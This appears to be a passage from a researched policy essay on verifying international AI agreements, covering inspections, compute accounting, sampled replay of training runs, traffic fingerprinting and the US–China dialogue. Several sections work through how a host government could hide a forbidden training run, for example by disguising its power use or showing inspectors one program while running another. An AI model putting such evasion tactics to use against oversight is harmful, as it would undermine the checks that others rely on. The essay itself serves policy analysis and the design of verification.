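Finally, inspectors would interview staff, who might know about a secret site or a forbidden run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider interviews relatively simple but can't say how well they would work, because that depends on how well staff can lie. The success of interviews also depends on how many people know. If 200 employees knew about a violation and each had a 1% chance of giving it away, inspectors would have about an 87% chance of learning of it. If only ten knew, the chance would be about 10%.

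### Scheduled visits, challenge inspections and permanent presence

Wasil and colleagues suggest New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, as a model for scheduled visits. It allowed 18 on-site inspections a year and set strict rules about what inspectors could do. They could, for example, confirm how many warhead-carrying vehicles were on a missile, or count the nuclear weapons on a bomber.

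Inspections that count the warheads on missiles are a good model for counting chips, but are less useful for checking what the chips do. A missile with too many warheads breaks the rules for as long as the warheads are on it, while a chip looks the same before, during and after a forbidden training run.

Eighteen visits a year might also be too few. If a country declared 200 data centres and inspectors chose 18 at random each year, each site would have a 9% chance of a visit that year. If a forbidden run at one site lasted a month and left no trace, the chance of a one-day visit during the run would be less than 1%.

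Inspectors could improve their chances of finding a violation by visiting sites they had reason to suspect. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can carry out challenge inspections, which a country can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. The same arrangement for AI could let inspectors visit an undeclared building, but only if someone already suspected it. The host might also have time to stop a program, even if it did not have time to move thousands of chips.

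Inspectors could be stationed permanently at a site, as they were at certain facilities under START I. This would give them the best chance of catching someone tampering with the hardware. But it would take many people, and inspectors still couldn't tell what the chips were computing by looking at them.

### What a perfect count leaves out

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips, each able to do 10^15 operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume the site achieves 40% of that speed. Inspectors count every chip and find the register is exactly right.

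The host secretly uses a tenth of the chips to train a model. Each day, they perform

10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10^23 operations

and so reach 10^25 operations in about 29 days. According to Wasil and colleagues, that is roughly what it took to train the most powerful models of 2024. With a limit of 10^26, the threshold in the Illinois law, the same chips would need more than nine months, but the whole site would need only 29 days.

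The inspectors could return after a month and truthfully report that every chip was in place and every seal intact, yet miss a training run that broke the agreement. The host might not know about the breach either, for example if two teams had trained the same model one after the other and each had reported only its own share of the computing operations.

Governments may want to exempt small data centres to save effort, but Scher and Thiergart warn that several sites with around 5,000 chips each could work together on a large training run. In this example, two such sites would be enough if the distance between them didn't slow training much.

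### Repeating a sample of the work

Inspectors could find out more by repeating some of the work the host says it did. Shavit proposed this for AI training in 2023, and other researchers have since developed the idea.

During training, the operator regularly saves checkpoints of the model and records everything needed to repeat the run, including the data, the settings and the starting point for any random choices. Inspectors pick some segments of the run at random. For each one, a data centre that both sides trust loads the checkpoint from the start of the segment, repeats the training, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The data centre can report whether they match without revealing anything else about the model.

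This takes far less computing power than repeating the whole run. If an operator divided a run of 10^25 operations into 10,000 equal segments and inspectors repeated 300 of them, the checks would take 3% of the original computation. A trusted data centre with 1,000 of the chips in the example could finish them in about nine days.

A match is good evidence that the operator trained the declared model in the declared way. Inspectors could also use the record to check other rules, such as a ban on certain training data. But the comparison may have to allow for small differences, because chips don't always give exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation. A host might design its code or data to exploit this tolerance, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to detect such fakes.

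Even a perfect match shows only that the declared run took place. The host could have used 90,000 chips for everything it declared and the other 10,000 for something else.

### Accounting for all the computing time

Compute accounting is meant to find the other 10,000, by checking whether enough computation is left unexplained for a violation:

unexplained computation = total possible − confirmed

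Over 90 days, the site in the example can do about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. A forbidden run of 10^25 operations is 3.2% of that, so inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the total to rule one out. Over a full year they would have to account for more than 99%. At a larger site, a run of the same size could be hidden in a smaller share of the work.

It may be difficult to count operations this precisely, even with an honest host. Chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. Scher and Thiergart give the example of an operator that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips did 1.5 × 10^25, including repeats. If inspectors accepted a gap of that size as normal, a dishonest operator could repeat fewer calculations and use the spare capacity for something else. Two declared runs of this size would leave room for a forbidden run of 10^25 operations.

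The total amount of computation is also uncertain. If engineers secretly raised the site from 40% to 50% of its maximum speed, the declared work would still account for everything inspectors expected to find. The extra capacity would perform 10^25 operations in less than 12 days. Power meters and other sensors could help inspectors notice the increase, but Baker and colleagues say researchers still have to work out how efficiently a given job can run on given hardware and how much power it should then use.

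Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues only try to catch violations that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. Using 10,000 chips for a month is near the bottom of that range. Violations much smaller than that range could fall within the margin of error.

Under the proposed plan, inspectors need to confirm four things: that the declared work happened as described, that it followed the rules, that known data centres did nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A sensible cheat would exploit whichever check is weakest. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching a violation of any of the first three kinds but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden data centre, the cheat would build a hidden one, and the overall chance of detection would be about 20%. Better accounting at declared sites could therefore push violations elsewhere, as it may have done in Iraq.

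### Checks that reveal less

Inspectors may be able to rule out a large training run without learning what the chips are computing. In large-scale training, many chips work on different data and constantly exchange corrections to the model. When a finished model answers questions in text, only a small group of chips needs to be closely connected, and little data besides the text has to enter or leave the group.

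Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. In their example, one group would need more than six years to do 10^25 operations. Inspectors could check the cables and leave cameras to monitor them, without seeing any code. But new training methods might work with slower connections, and the limits could also prevent the site from running models that handle images or video.

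Power use could provide another clue, because training and answering questions often draw power in different patterns. A host could disguise the pattern, perhaps by slowing its training by 20%. In the example, this would lengthen the run from 29 days to about 36, a short delay in exchange for concealment. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could make this harder by reading the code once while measuring the power it used. Afterwards, they would monitor only the power, and ask to see the code again if the pattern changed.

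*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes that inspectors monitor the data centre's connection to the outside world. They would record a short mathematical fingerprint, called a hash, of all data going in or out, along with the time. The host might later have to show that its declared work matches these fingerprints. If it had secretly trained a model and sent it out over the network, the traffic would not match the declaration. Inspectors would still need to watch the doors, because someone could carry the model out on a disk. The method also does not establish whether the declared work was allowed.

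### Whether access can replace technology

In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated how long it would take to get various methods ready:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Register of chips and their locations | Under 1 year |
| Counting and identifying chips on site | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors' cameras in data centres | Under 1 year |
| Limits on connections between groups of chips | Under 1 year |
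| Compute accounting | Under 1 year |
| Repeating sampled work in a trusted data centre | 1 to 5 years |
| Secure devices that monitor or restrict each chip | 2 to 5 years |

The estimate for compute accounting seems optimistic, because some of the best evidence would come from repeating a sample of the work, and the method for doing that could take years longer to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to rely on cruder evidence.

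The secure devices are still mostly designs. In one version, a small extra processor would sit next to each AI chip and check what it was doing. Both would be inside a case that destroyed the chip if anyone tried to open it.

Scher and Thiergart argue that governments could often make up for immature technology by giving inspectors more access. If no device can safely report what a chip is running, an inspector could read the code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) says in its *Summary* of their work that in-person inspections could begin "almost immediately with current technology". MIRI believes that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone, so it has a strong reason to want an agreement soon.

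Baker and colleagues agree that interviews and rewards for whistleblowers could provide some assurance with little preparation. But they expect that governments will be able to get around the technical methods, whether inside the chips or attached to them, until researchers have made substantial progress. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), however, suggests that governments could check compliance with rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

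These views are closer than they sound. Scher and Thiergart also say that the "vast majority" of the methods they examined need years of research. Much of the disagreement is about whether an inspector who reads some code can be sure that the chips are running it. Scher and Thiergart admit that this could be difficult. A host could show the inspector one program and run another. To detect this, the inspector would need tools that the host doesn't control.

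More access therefore seems a good substitute for technology in establishing where the chips are, because people can count chips, fit seals and watch doors. It is a much poorer substitute in establishing what 100,000 chips computed last month. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as "currently deployable", but this rating applies only to the visits themselves. The paper notes that they can't provide continuous monitoring, which AAL-4 would require.

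Governments still have to agree which chips to count as AI chips before anyone can count them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to check and enforce international AI agreements, leaves out consumer graphics chips and ordinary processors, but says further research is needed on whether anyone could use them to violate an agreement.

### What the host would have to reveal

A government might refuse inspections even if it were complying with the agreement, because the code and records that inspectors need contain a model's design and often its weights. Scher and Thiergart think that in some futures this could be among a government's most sensitive information, comparable to the location of its nuclear weapons.

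For inspectors to rerun a sample of the host's work in a trusted data centre, the host would have to give that data centre nearly everything a rival would need to copy the model. Both governments would have to believe that the building, its chips and its software had no hidden way to leak the information, which is especially hard if one country's companies made the chips. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with small clusters that both sides can guard. Inspectors could also live at the site and have little contact with their home country, though few experts would want to do this.

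A refusal is hard for inspectors to interpret, because a host protecting a trade secret and a host hiding a forbidden run could give the same reason for keeping a room locked. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. That would discourage cheats from using secrecy as an excuse, but governments would probably sign only if they trusted the protections for their secrets.

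Baker and colleagues warn that the checks could also slow useful research, or give whoever runs them too much information and power. Limiting inspections to very large computing projects would reduce these risks, as would requiring several governments to approve any penalty.

### Chip factories and developers

Inspections of chip factories could help reveal undeclared data centres. Fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. If inspectors knew how many chips had left those factories, they could subtract the number that countries had declared or destroyed to find how many were missing.

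Suppose the factories had made 5 million chips and inspectors could find 4.95 million. The missing 1% would be 50,000 chips, five times the 10,000 used for the secret run in the example. Some might be in a hidden data centre, while others might have been scrapped without any paperwork. Comparing the number of chips made with the number found would work much better for new chips than for the millions sold before anyone was counting. A country could also evade this check by building a secret factory, but Scher and Thiergart think governments could probably prevent that for years by tracking the specialised machines such a factory needs.

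Inspectors at a factory could also take chips off the production line to check that they contained any monitoring features the agreement required. This could reveal a missing feature, but a well-hidden flaw in the design would be much harder to find.

Visits to developers would help inspectors judge whether declared work followed the rules. Inspectors would need to be experts in AI and would face the same problems as the auditors and evaluators who already work with these companies, such as confirming that the model they tested was the one in use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running both the tested model and the one in use in a protected part of a chip, which could prove that their code and weights were identical, but they warn that existing chips may not be secure enough to stop a determined government from cheating.

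### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI risks, but as far as is publicly known, by the end of November 2026 they had not agreed to any inspections, chip registers or other ways to check on each other.

In September, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official statements. The American statement uses "SI", for super intelligence, President Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese one uses "AI". The difference may be harmless in a statement about talks, but an agreement with inspections would need a shared definition of what it covered.

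US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the United States and China to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Each side could learn from the other's methods, but it would still have to trust the results the other reported.

Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, without saying what these would be. Bessent later said they had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. Such a commitment would also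 be extremely difficult to check, because an inspector can't tell from a chip count whether an officer considered an AI system's recommendation or simply approved it.

The incident channel would depend on what each government knew and chose to report. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would first need rules requiring their companies to report serious incidents. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former US National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could agree on for now.
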